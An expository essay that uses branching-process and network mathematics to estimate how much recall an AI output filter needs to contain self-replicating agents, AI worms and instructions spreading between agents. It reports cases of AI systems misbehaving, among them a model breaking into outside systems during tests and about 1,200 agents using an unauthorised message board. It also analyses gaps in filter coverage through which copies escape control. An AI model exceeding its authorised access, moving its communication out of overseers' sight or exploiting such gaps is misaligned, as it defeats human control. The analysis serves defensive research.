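# When a filter's small leak rate still lets harmful AI outputs spread

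## Filters, leaks and outputs that multiply

Companies that run AI systems commonly use a filter, a program that checks each of a model's outputs (an answer, a file, a command about to run) before it reaches its recipient and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The filter is often a smaller AI model. No filter catches everything, and developers often judge a filter by one figure, the share of dangerous outputs it catches. Whether 99% is good enough depends on what happens after a dangerous output gets through.

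Some harmful outputs are each read by only one person, such as working instructions for a fraud. If users get a model to produce 10,000 of these in a year, a filter that stops 99% of them lets 100 through. A filter that misses half as many lets 50 through, which halves the harm. The harm stays proportional to the leak rate, however small that rate becomes.

The other output is a command that an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer as well as answering questions, uses to start more agents like itself. Suppose each harmful agent tries to start 50 more, and the filter inspects every attempt and catches 99 in 100. On average, one new agent gets through for every two existing ones, so 100 leaked agents lead to 50 more, then 25, and the spread stops after about 200 agents in total. If each agent instead tries to start 200, the same filter lets through an average of two new agents for each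 existing one. The original 100 then lead to 200 more, then 400, and the tenth round adds more than 100,000.

Halving the filter's miss rate also has a different effect when outputs multiply. With 50 attempts per agent, it cuts the total from 200 agents to about 67, because fewer agents get through at the start and each produces fewer successors. With 1,000 attempts per agent, it lowers the average number of successors from ten to five, and growth continues almost as before.

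Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proved a version of this for agents that pass the authority to take irreversible actions on to other agents. In Wang's model, each agent with authority has a small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe itself. The effect of lowering p depends on the average number of new agents that inherit each agent's authority. When that average is below one, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the chain shrinks in proportion to p. At exactly one, it shrinks only with the square root of p. Above one, it never shrinks to zero, however reliable each agent becomes, because the chain can go on forever and keep creating chances for failure. If p is one in a thousand and the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events), the chance of catastrophe is about 0.2% at an average of one half, 4% at an average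 of one and 80% at an average of two. The 80% figure assumes an idealised chain with no limit on its length, in which agents fail independently of each other. Wang's numerical studies are also synthetic and do not estimate the safety of any deployed system.

### The basic terms

*Recall* is the share of dangerous items that a filter catches, and the *leak rate* is the share that it misses. A filter that stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous outputs has a recall of 99% and a leak rate of 1%. Both figures are hard to measure because they depend on knowing what the filter missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a small example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a fourth, which came to light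 later. Recall on the known incidents was therefore three in four, and any undiscovered incident would lower it.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 harmless outputs, the rate is 2%. This rate should be read alongside recall, because an operator can always raise recall by accepting more false positives, and a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. On a service with a million harmless outputs a day, a 2% rate means 20,000 needless blocks a day, which limits how strict the operator can make the filter.

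A *copy* is one instance of whatever spreads, such as a running agent, an agent session that has adopted an unsafe plan, or a file. If one person posts a harmful file and four others repost it, there are five copies. A *seed* is a copy that did not come from an earlier copy, like the first of those five posts. Copying in this sense is broader than AI self-replication as usually understood. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an agent as replicating only when it deploys a complete working replica of itself, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on other machines without human supervision.

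The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy produces without a filter. If nine out of ten agents start no others and the tenth starts 30, R is 3. The *effective reproduction number*, m, is the same average with filters, limits and removal in place. A filter that stops 27 of those 30 new agents reduces m to 0.3.

The *threshold* is m = 1. At m = 0.9, a hundred copies produce on average 90 in the next generation, then 81, and fewer than one by the fiftieth. At m = 1.1, a hundred become 110, then 121, and about 12,000 by the fiftieth. Even above the threshold, many chains die out early by chance. An *outbreak* is a chain that survives this stage and continues until it runs out of targets or somebody stops it.

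Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases and warn against reading too much into it. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) points out that it counts new cases per existing case, so it doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads or how severe it is. Its value depends on how people live and mix as well as on the pathogen, and the paper cites a review in which the feasible values for measles alone run from 3.7 to 203.3. An AI agent's R similarly depends on how many machines it can reach, or on how many other agents read what it writes, so a value from one test network may not carry over to the next.

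### Three kinds of spread

Agents can act as worms, which *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines as programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human input. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm and released it in a sealed test network of 33 machines. It reached about 62% of them on average. Such experiments give the agent a lot of help. In another, covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers told the models to replicate and pointed them at systems with deliberate weaknesses. Zhou and Freeman expect that small models may be able to replicate across household devices such as television boxes within months, though perhaps with a doubling time of days. A replicator that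 slow can still have an R well above one, but its slowness gives defenders time to remove copies, which lowers m.

Unsafe behaviour can also pass from agent to agent through messages or shared files. An instruction or plan multiplies as each agent that takes it up writes it into something another agent later reads, without any program moving to a new machine. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), such an instruction reached 60–80% of the agents, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. The agents were personal assistants that could not contact one another directly, but they copied the instruction into ordinary documents that their users exchanged. Opportunities for this kind of spread increase as agents interact more with one another. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), interaction among agents could plausibly come to exceed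 all interaction that involves people.

Finally, harmful artifacts can spread without an AI agent. These may be files, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or models without safeguards. A person may download an artifact and post it elsewhere, or a developer may collect it with other training data and train a new model on it. R then depends on people's habits and the size of audiences. The AI company's filter may check the artifact only once, when the model produces it.

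### Three routes from a small leak to a catastrophe

Leaked copies can sustain their own growth, as with the agents that each tried to start 200 others. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, states as a general observation that populations of reproducing agents have a tipping point, below which harmful variants are contained and above which they take over exponentially. Where that point lies in a given system has to be measured. Above it, the number of agents that leaked at the start soon stops mattering much. At m = 2, with Poisson numbers of successors, about one chain in five dies out by chance, so if three agents leak, the chance that all three chains die out is below 1%. A filter improvement that leaves m above one makes an outbreak somewhat less likely and slows its growth, but does not rule it out. The recall needed to bring m below one depends on R.

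Harmful outputs may still do great damage when their spread can't sustain itself, if enough chains begin. If each copy leads on average to m new copies, and m is below the threshold of 1, one seed leads on average to 1/(1 − m) copies, including itself. That is two copies at m = 0.5, ten at m = 0.9 and a hundred at m = 0.99. At m = 0.9, a million seeds would therefore lead to about ten million copies, even though each chain eventually dies out.

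AI companies handle enough outputs that a very large number of seeds can easily arise. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Suppose one in 10,000 of that many transcripts contained a dangerous output capable of spreading, and a filter caught 99% of them. That would leave 481 seeds, which would lead to about 4,800 copies at m = 0.9. The harm on this route is proportional to the number of seeds, as it was with the fraud instructions, but the multiplier depends on how close m is to one.

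Some outputs do all their harm with a single copy, so the harm is just as great when R is zero. A missing step in making a weapon of mass casualties would be such an output, if it reached one person able and willing to use it. Anthropic's risk report gives the production of novel chemical and biological weapons a separate threat model. The chance that at least one such output gets through rises quickly with the number of attempts. If a filter has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, then 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. At a leak rate of 0.1%, 100 attempts still give almost 10%. Real attempts are seldom independent. Near-identical requests tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers these figures, while a person who learns from each failure raises them.

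An output can take more than one of these routes. In Wang's model, every agent in the chain can cause the catastrophe alone, and growth matters only because it adds more agents that might cause it.

### Where the mathematics comes from

The theory of such chains, called *branching processes*, began with surnames. In 1845 the French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé considered when a family name dies out if each man has a random number of sons, and he saw that the answer changes when the average number of sons passes one. Francis Galton posed the problem again in 1873. Henry William Watson found only one of the two roots his equation can have, so he wrongly concluded that every family name eventually dies out. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury trace the idea's many rediscoveries, including one by Hawkins and Ulam in 1944 for neutrons in uranium. A mass of uranium is critical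 when each neutron leads, on average, to exactly one more.

Epidemiology reached the threshold through work on malaria. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* recounts how Ronald Ross proved that malaria can be stopped without killing every mosquito, as long as the number of mosquitoes per person falls below a critical level. This precedent gives hope that an imperfect filter can be enough. George Macdonald took the reproduction number from demography and used it in his malaria models of 1952, according to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2023), in *Etymologia*. Researchers have since used branching processes to approximate the beginning of an epidemic, and Jacob (2010), in *Branching Processes*, starts from this use to develop more general models. Where it matters who has contact with whom, they also use a second theory, percolation, which studies whether random links join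 into a path across a whole network. *Epidemic Percolation Networks, Epidemic Outcomes, and Interventions* connects the two.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) applied the method to computer worms in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*. They counted the initially infected machines as generation zero, the machines those infect as generation one, and so on. Their model covers a worm's early phase, when few machines are infected and fresh targets are plentiful, and it assumes that every infected machine infects others independently and with the same odds.

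## The recall a filter needs when every copy passes through it

In the simplest case, a filter inspects every handover, meaning every attempt by a copy to produce another copy, and misses each one with the same probability. The recall it needs then depends only on R. Many real filters cover only part of the traffic, so they need higher recall on the part they do cover.

### From the reproduction number to the required recall

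The standard model is the Galton–Watson process, which counts copies by generation, starting from a single seed. Each copy produces a random number of copies in the next generation, drawn independently from the same distribution. The chain ends when a generation has no copies.

Take a self-copying agent with R = 20. A filter with 94% recall lets 6% of the attempts through, so each agent gains 1.2 successors on average. In general,

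m = R(1 − r)

The first generation after the seed has m copies on average, the second has m², and the nth has mⁿ. The chance that a generation contains any copies at all cannot exceed the average number it contains. When m is below one, mⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the chance that the chain is still alive shrinks with it. Every chain therefore dies out if R(1 − r) is below one, which is the same condition as

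r > 1 − 1/R

In other words, the filter must miss fewer than one attempt in R.

| R | Recall must exceed | Recall for chains that average two copies | m with a 99% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 95% | 97.5% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 10 |

A filter with 99% recall is more than enough at R = 20, exactly at the threshold at R = 100, and far too weak at R = 1,000. Raising recall by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, means eliminating nine out of ten of the remaining misses.

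Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccination. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) derives 1 − 1/R as the share of a population that must be immune to make a major outbreak impossible. For a disease with a reproduction number of 1.5, that share is 33%. The analogy is limited because a vaccine protects a person against every later contact, while a filter stops one handover and leaves the target open to the next attempt. This difference doesn't change the threshold, but it does change how large an outbreak gets when the threshold isn't met.

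Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, applied the model to AI agents that ask permission to start other agents. Each agent makes b requests, and the software that runs the agents approves each one with probability p. Here b corresponds to R and p to the leak rate, so m = bp, and the population stays contained if p is no higher than 1/b. Takashita simulated this with two, four and eight requests per agent and counted a run as an escape when it reached 100,000 agents. With eight requests, no run escaped at m = 0.9, 21% escaped at m = 1.1 and 97% escaped at m = 3, where reaching 100,000 agents took a median of 11 generations. The results closely match the theory because the simulated agents follow its rules, so they confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about how real agents behave.

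An operator who approves only the requests that look reasonable has set p without measuring it. Even refusing four requests in five gives m = 1.6 when each agent makes eight requests, and about 70% of chains then escape. Takashita concludes that denial is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. Calling denial unnecessary goes too far, because refusals keep p below 1/b, and further refusals still make the chains shorter.

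### The chance that one seed causes an outbreak

Britton works out how often a chain above the threshold still dies out by chance. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one copy dies out. If that copy produces j new copies, all j of their chains have to die out too, which has probability q multiplied by itself j times. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

q = E(q^X)

where X is the random number of new copies and E means the average. One is always a solution (it is the root at which Watson stopped), but the true probability is the smallest solution between zero and one.

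Solving the equation requires the distribution of X. When a copy makes many attempts and each has a small chance of getting through, the number of successes is close to a Poisson distribution. Writing s = 1 − q for the chance of an outbreak, the equation then becomes

s = 1 − exp(−ms)

With R = 20 and 94% recall, m is 1.2 and s is 0.31, so about 31% of seeds cause an outbreak. The other 69% start chains that die out, and nearly half of those end with the seed itself. The Poisson approximation is fairly accurate here. If every agent makes exactly 20 attempts, rather than 20 on average, 33% of seeds cause an outbreak.

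Just above the threshold, the outbreak chance is roughly 2(m − 1), which follows from an expansion in *A point process describing the component sizes in the critical window*. At m = 1.05 this gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.4%. In the example, m reaches 1.05 when recall falls to 94.75%, a quarter of a percentage point short of the requirement, and roughly one seed in eleven then starts an outbreak. At m = 1.2 the rule gives 40%, which overestimates the chance.

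Several seeds remove most of the protection that luck provides. If N seeds start independent chains, the chance that all of them die out is (1 − s) to the power N, so the chance of at least one outbreak is

1 − (1 − s)^N

At m = 1.2, the chance of an outbreak is 53% with two seeds, 85% with five and 98% with ten. If the filter also checks the outputs that would start new chains, it reduces the number of seeds. With 50 such outputs and 94% recall, three seeds get through on average, and the overall chance of an outbreak is 61%.

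### How large a chain grows before it dies out

Raising recall from 94% to 96% lowers m to 0.8, so every chain eventually ends. The average number of copies per seed is the sum of the generations' average sizes, 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), which is five at 96% recall and 1.25 at 99%.

Most chains are smaller than the average and a few are much larger. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, derive the full distribution. In a chain of exactly k copies, every copy except the seed has one parent, so the k copies must together produce k − 1 new ones. That condition alone is not enough, because the chain might have run out of copies before reaching the kth. If one arranges the k offspring counts in a circle, only one of the k possible starting points gives a chain that lasts to the end. The probability of a chain of size k is therefore 1/k times the probability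 that k copies produce k − 1 successors in total. With Poisson numbers of successors, this becomes

P(k copies) = e^(−mk) (mk)^(k−1) / k!

which is the Borel distribution. Its variance is m/(1 − m)³.

At 96% recall, 45% of chains consist of the seed alone and 79% have five copies or fewer, but about one in a hundred reaches 50 or more. The mean is five copies and the standard deviation is ten. Wang also warns that a particular chain of agents with authority to act may be much larger than its expected size, so a limit on the average does not replace a limit on each chain.

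The table below shows the R = 20 example at different levels of recall. The last column assumes that the filter also checks 1,000 dangerous outputs that would each start a chain.

| Recall | m | Outbreak chance per seed | Mean chain size | Standard deviation | Total copies from 1,000 dangerous first outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 80% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 94% | 1.2 | 31% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
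| 95% | 1.0 | 0% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 96% | 0.8 | 0% | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 0% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 75 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0% | 1.25 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Going from 96% to 97% removes only a quarter of the misses but more than 60% of the copies.

In the row for 95%, the average chain size has no limit even though every chain dies out. This is possible because, when m is close to one, the average decline per generation is small compared with random variation. Suppose a chain has 100 copies in its current generation. At m = 0.8, it loses 20 of them on average in the next, while random variation is about nine copies either way, so the decline soon outweighs the variation. At m = 0.99, it loses one copy on average, and random variation is about ten. Chance can then keep the chain going for a very long time, or make it several times larger before it dies out.

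At exactly m = 1, with Poisson numbers of successors, a chain has about a 2/n chance of still being alive after n generations, and the surviving chains average about n/2 copies each in that generation. After 100 generations, about 2% of chains remain, with an average of 50 current copies each. *Exponential approximation for the nearly critical Galton-Watson process* (2010) recounts that Yaglom proved in 1947 that the sizes of surviving chains approach an exponential distribution, and that Fahady, Quine and Vere-Jones showed in 1971 that the same holds as m approaches one. This distribution is very wide, so among the chains alive at generation 100, about a tenth would have more than 115 copies and another tenth would have five or fewer.

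This slow decay can also distort calculations. Takashita lists predicted escape chances of 1–2% at exactly m = 1, where the theory gives zero. These values match the chance of surviving about 200 generations, so the calculation probably stopped there.

The main problem for an operator whose filter is just past the threshold is that R is never known exactly. A 96% filter gives m = 0.8 if R is 20. If R is actually 25, m is 1; if R is 30, m is 1.2 and 31% of seeds cause outbreaks. The operator may not be able to detect the error from early records. A filter with m = 0.95 is good enough and one with m = 1.05 is not, but the share of seeds that produce no copies is similar, at 39% and 35%. It would take several hundred observed seeds to tell the two filters apart.

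### When a few copies do most of the copying

The Poisson distribution fits when all copies have the same expected number of successors, but in practice one agent may run for a minute and another for a week. Britton models a disease whose infectious period varies similarly, with an exponential distribution, and finds that the chance of an outbreak is 1 − 1/m. At m = 1.2 that is 17%, about half the Poisson figure for the same average number of successors.

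Epidemiologists usually describe uneven spread with the negative binomial distribution. In this model, each copy's expected number of successors follows a gamma distribution with mean m, and its actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that expectation. The dispersion parameter k (unrelated to the chain size k in the Borel formula) sets how much the expected number varies between copies. The variance of the actual number is m + m²/k, so a small k means very uneven spread. Britton's case corresponds to k = 1, and the plain Poisson distribution is the limit as k becomes very large.

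Most of the studies reviewed in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* measured k in this way. According to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, when k is small, it roughly equals the share of carriers who cause 80% of new infections. The paper puts k at about 0.1 for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

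With a negative binomial distribution, the outbreak chance solves

1 − s = (1 + ms/k)^(−k)

A filter that misses every attempt with the same probability lowers m but leaves k unchanged. If the agents with R = 20 have k = 0.1, 94% recall again gives m = 1.2, but the chance of an outbreak is only 3.2%. About 77% of copies produce no successors, compared with 30% in the Poisson case, so most chains end before they include a prolific copy.

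Unevenness means fewer chains survive, but it does not change the average number of copies per seed, so the surviving chains are larger. At m = 1.2, that average is 38 in the twentieth generation. Nearly all of these copies come from 31% of chains in the Poisson case, with about 120 copies each, and from only 3.2% of chains when k = 0.1, with about 1,200 each.

In the classic work on this, *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used contact-tracing data from eight diseases that pass directly between people and found that infectiousness was often highly skewed. When they put this variation into a branching process, diseases died out more often than models based on averages predicted, and outbreaks were rarer but more explosive.

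An operator who faces one or two leaks is much safer at k = 0.1 than in the Poisson case, but with 100 leaks, the chance of at least one outbreak is still 96%. A run of harmless leaks is also weak evidence that the filter is strong enough, because at m = 1.2 and k = 0.1, there is a 52% chance that 20 leaks in a row all die out.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also compared two ways of applying the same amount of control. One reduces every carrier's infectiousness by a proportion c. The other completely blocks a randomly chosen proportion c of carriers and leaves the rest alone. Both reduce the average to R(1 − c), so they have the same threshold. The researchers found that when c is too small to reach that threshold, extinction is more likely if some carriers are fully blocked than if all are partly controlled.

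A filter on every handover resembles the evenly spread control, and shutting down some agents before they copy themselves resembles the full block. In the example with R = 20 and c = 94%, the outbreak chance per seed is 31% with the evenly spread control (assuming Poisson successors) and 1.9% with the full block. The whole difference comes from the seed, which the full block stops 94% of the time. If the seed isn't blocked, it has on average 1.2 unblocked successors, and the outbreak chance is again 31%. Once a chain is under way, both controls let it grow by the same factor in each generation. A filter that also checks the seed's release lowers the outbreak chance to 1.9% too.

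Blocking the agents that spread the most can reduce R much more than blocking the same number at random. If a tenth of the agents cause 80% of the spread and the operator can recognise and stop them in advance, R falls from 20 to 4, and the filter then needs a recall above 75% instead of 95%. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also found large gains from such targeting in their models, but stressed that it requires some way to predict who will be highly infectious.

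Estimates of k depend heavily on how complete the records are. As a check, *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* drops the cases at the ends of recorded chains, assuming that investigators missed the people those cases infected. This raised the estimates about tenfold. The median for SARS became 0.87, which indicates only mildly uneven spread, and the spread of MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer counted as uneven. Logs of AI agents could have the same flaw, since a copy with no recorded successors may have successors on machines that nobody monitors. A cautious operator would therefore use the Poisson figure for the chance of an outbreak and a small k to estimate how fast one might grow.

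Uneven spread also matters below the threshold. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur even when the reproduction number is below one. These outbreaks still end on their own, but they can be far larger than average. At m = 0.8, uneven spread with k = 0.1 leaves the mean chain at five copies but raises the standard deviation from 10 to 30.

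### Shared misses, limited targets and a changing R

The formulas assume that the filter's misses are independent, targets never run out, and R stays fixed. The first assumption fails when a copy gets through because of a feature that its descendants share. The filter's recall on those descendants is then lower than its average recall.

The second assumption is reasonable at first but wrong later, because in a finite population some attempts eventually reach a target that already holds a copy. This is the birthday problem, in which a room needs surprisingly few people before two share a birthday. Britton and Pardoux show that with n targets the branching process remains a good description as long as the number of copies is small compared with the square root of n. That square root is 1,000 for a million targets, about 32 for 1,000 targets, and about six for the 33 machines in the test network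 of Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. The formula for s therefore describes whether a chain takes off in a large network, but it is of little use for a worm that has already taken over half of a small one.

What happens after take-off follows from a different argument. To remain free of copies, a target has to escape every copy that the outbreak produces. If the outbreak eventually reaches a fraction z of all targets, then

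1 − z = exp(−mz)

Britton tested the theory with 10,000 simulated epidemics in a community of 1,000, each starting from one case with a reproduction number of 1.5. The theory predicted that 66.7% would die out early, and 67.8% did. Nearly all the rest ended within 100 infections of the predicted 583.

This equation has the same form as the one for s, so at m = 1.2 the answer is again 31%. In a network of a million equally connected machines, a seed that takes off despite the 94% filter would reach about 310,000 of them. If the operator had instead made 94% of the machines immune, as a vaccine would, m would also be 1.2, but only 60,000 machines could be infected, and an outbreak would reach about 19,000. The filter allows an outbreak nearly 17 times as large because every machine can still be infected by a later attempt. Even 310,000 may be too low, since the equation treats each machine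 as immune after its first infection, and a machine that someone cleans without fixing the weakness can be infected again.

A finite population also limits chains at the threshold itself, where the simple model puts no limit on their average size. With n targets, the largest chains have on the order of n^(2/3) copies, the scale that *A point process describing the component sizes in the critical window* uses for random networks. For a million targets, that is about 10,000 copies.

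Running out of targets lowers the number of successors per copy as an outbreak grows, but cooperation between copies could raise it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that try to gain computing resources and use them to add more agents. If the agents work separately, a population of any size grows when each agent's chance of success exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost in each round and κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success. If the agents pool their efforts, the chance of success rises with the size of the group. A small group may then shrink while a larger group of identical agents grows, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect.

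Suppose κ is 2 and μ is 10%, so the critical chance of success is 5%. Ten agents that succeed 3% of the time will tend to die out. If a thousand agents working together succeed 8% of the time, their number grows, and a filter strong enough for the ten is too weak for the thousand. The formula for N independent seeds then no longer holds. A hundred small leaks might all die out if they are spread over a year, while the same number of agents released together could pass the critical size.

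Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not estimate a critical size for any real system. They also hold μ and κ constant, although a larger group might be easier to detect or might run out of available computers, and either would slow growth. Still, the model is a reason not to rely on tests with a handful of agents. Crawley and Tanaka propose deploying gradually larger populations in controlled environments, measuring how the agents' ability to break into systems changes with their number, and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models.

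## Where the filter stands and the shape of the network

The rule that a filter must miss fewer than one attempt in R assumes that the filter checks every handover. If an AI company's filter checks a file only when the model produces it, people can pass the file on by email or on forums without another check.

### A check at the source only

If users make N attempts to obtain a dangerous output that can spread, a filter with recall r lets N(1 − r) seeds out on average. Each seed starts an outbreak with probability s. Because nothing checks the later copies, s depends on R and not on the filter. The expected number of outbreaks is

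N(1 − r)s

This number is proportional to the leak rate, as with outputs that never multiply, so recall has no threshold here.

If there are a million attempts in a year and each leaked seed has a probability s = 0.5 of starting an outbreak, a filter with 99% recall lets through 10,000 seeds, which cause about 5,000 outbreaks. With 99.99% recall, there are still about 50 outbreaks a year, or about one a week. Keeping the expected number below 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, requires a leak rate below 2 in 10 million.

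Even fairly slow spread can give an s of 0.5. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, this s corresponds to R = 1.39, and a filter on every handover would prevent all outbreaks with a recall of just over 28%. The table below compares the two filter positions. Its last column shows how many misses a source filter can allow while keeping the expected number of outbreaks from a million attempts below 0.1.

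| R | Outbreak chance per seed | Recall needed on every handover | Misses allowed per 10 million attempts at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 5.7 |
| 1.39 | 50% | 28% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

When the filter is at the source, R hardly matters once it is above two. The number of attempts matters much more, since ten times as many attempts require a tenth of the leak rate. Uneven spread helps only a little. At R = 20 with a dispersion parameter of 0.1, s falls to 35%, which raises the allowable leak rate to about three misses per 10 million.

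A source filter does more good when a second filter checks the handovers. With R = 20 and a million attempts, a source filter with 99% recall lets out 10,000 seeds. If another filter catches 96% of handovers, m is 0.8, so there is no outbreak and those seeds lead to about 50,000 copies in total. Without the source filter, the total would be about five million.

### Filters that see only part of the traffic

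Many filters check some handovers and never see the rest. Let f be the share of handovers that the filter checks. Those get through with probability 1 − r and the others always do, so

m = R(1 − fr)

With R = 20, a perfect filter on 90% of the traffic still leaves m = 2, and about 80% of seeds then cause an outbreak. Containment requires coverage times recall (fr) to exceed 95%, so each must be above 95%, and a filter with 97% recall needs about 98% coverage. At 90% coverage, even a perfect filter cannot contain anything with an R above 10.

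The same arithmetic applies to vaccination. If a vaccine protects a share E of the people who receive it, the share of the population that must be vaccinated to stop the disease is (1 − 1/R)/E. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, report that 95% of the population must be immunised against measles. If that means 95% must be immune, a vaccine that protects only 94% of recipients cannot stop measles even if everyone takes it.

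For AI systems, the largest gap in coverage may come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filter. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested used a language model that runs on a single graphics processor. A filter on a company's own service would check none of the handovers made by such a worm. Platforms that run no filter leave a similar gap. The share f should count only handovers that would succeed if unchecked, so a weak open model that seldom copies itself successfully lowers f less than its number of attempts suggests.

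Operators can also overlook a channel. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents to see whether agents on separate tasks could exchange information. In one, two test environments with default settings could pass data to each other, although nobody had meant to connect them. Another set-up blocked the exchange by giving each environment its own network. The paper also describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It is still unclear how the agents first found the board. A filter on the intended channels between agents would have missed this traffic, but a filter on every command an agent issues could at least have checked the posts.

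Some channels carry nothing that a filter could recognise as harmful. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes trading agents connected only through a price. A compromised agent can push the price down, and the others then sell for sound reasons.

The formula for m also assumes that checked and unchecked handovers mix evenly. For populations of several types, Wu and colleagues use a matrix that lists the average number of new unsafe sessions of each type caused by one session of each type. The threshold is reached when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population eventually grows in each generation, equals one. If some machines have a perfect filter and others have none, only handovers between unfiltered machines contribute to growth. With R = 20, growth stops if unfiltered machines direct 4% of their attempts at one another, because m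 is then 0.8. If they direct 80% at one another, m is 16, even if they account for a tiny part of all traffic.

### Removing links until the network falls apart

So far, we have assumed that a copy could reach any target. Most agents and people contact only a limited set of others, and who these are affects how far a copy spreads. Percolation theory represents the participants as nodes and their contacts as links. It describes when randomly removing nodes or links breaks the *giant cluster*, a connected group that contains a sizeable share of the network, into small pieces. Removing a node represents making a machine immune, and removing a link represents blocking a handover. Moore and Newman (2000), in *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks*, solve both versions for networks with mostly local links and a few long-range ones. An epidemic becomes possible when the largest cluster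 is comparable in size to the whole population.

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) extended this to networks with any mix of well-connected and poorly connected nodes. Let T be the probability that a copy at one end of a link passes to the other end while it is active. If we mark each link with probability T, the outbreak from a seed eventually covers exactly the nodes the seed can reach along marked links. A large outbreak is therefore possible only if the marked links form a giant cluster.

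A node's *degree*, k, is its number of links. A copy that arrives along a random link is more likely to land on a node with a high degree, because such a node has more links by which to arrive. It then has k − 1 other links to use. The average number of onward links is (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. Multiplying by T gives the average number of new copies, which reaches one at

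T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

If every node has four links, each copy has three onward links and the threshold T_c is one third. Unequal degrees raise ⟨k²⟩ and lower the threshold. Newman checked the theory on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes. In one case the formula gave a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave about 0.32. A model with the same average number of transmissions per carrier but no network gave 0.558, which would have made a far higher transmission rate seem safe.

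The shape of the network alone can also move a group of AI agents across the threshold of 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how unsupported claims spread among agents with no defence in place. The reproduction number was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 on a network with a few highly connected agents. The ring was already below the threshold without a filter, while the other network would need a filter with about 17% recall on every handover to bring it down to 1.

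T covers all of a copy's attempts across a link, so it rises when the copy can try the same target repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter and a copy tries each contact 100 times, T is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A filter that blocks the sender after the first detection would prevent most of these retries.

### Hubs

In an otherwise random network where 99% of agents have four links and the remaining 1%, the hubs, have 400, the average degree is about eight. If half of all links transmit when there is no filter, an operator who looked only at the average would conclude that each copy produces about four others and that 75% recall is enough.

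The filter must stop about 99% of handovers. Hubs are rare, but they hold half of all link ends, so a copy that follows a random link has a 50% chance of reaching a hub, where it finds 399 onward links. Copies find 202 onward links on average, which puts the transmission threshold at T_c = 0.5%. Without a filter, half of the links transmit, so R is 101, and the filter has to bring it below 1.

If the operator blocks all the hubs, about half of the remaining agents' links become unusable. Each copy then has an average of 1.5 usable onward links, and the threshold rises to 67%. Only 50% of links transmit, so every chain dies out even without a filter. A chain that starts at an ordinary agent reaches about five agents on average.

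| Measure | m without a filter | Recall then needed on the remaining links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 99% |
| Block 1% of agents at random | 100 | 99% |
| Cap the hubs at 100 links | 11 | 91% |
| Block 90% of the hubs | 11 | 91% |
| Block 99% of the hubs | 1.7 | 43% |
| Block all the hubs | 0.75 | none |

Blocking the hubs works only if the operator finds nearly all of them. In this example, the operator would have to block about 399 of every 400 hubs to do without a filter. The hubs may also be the agents that do the most useful work, such as an agent that assigns tasks to all the others.

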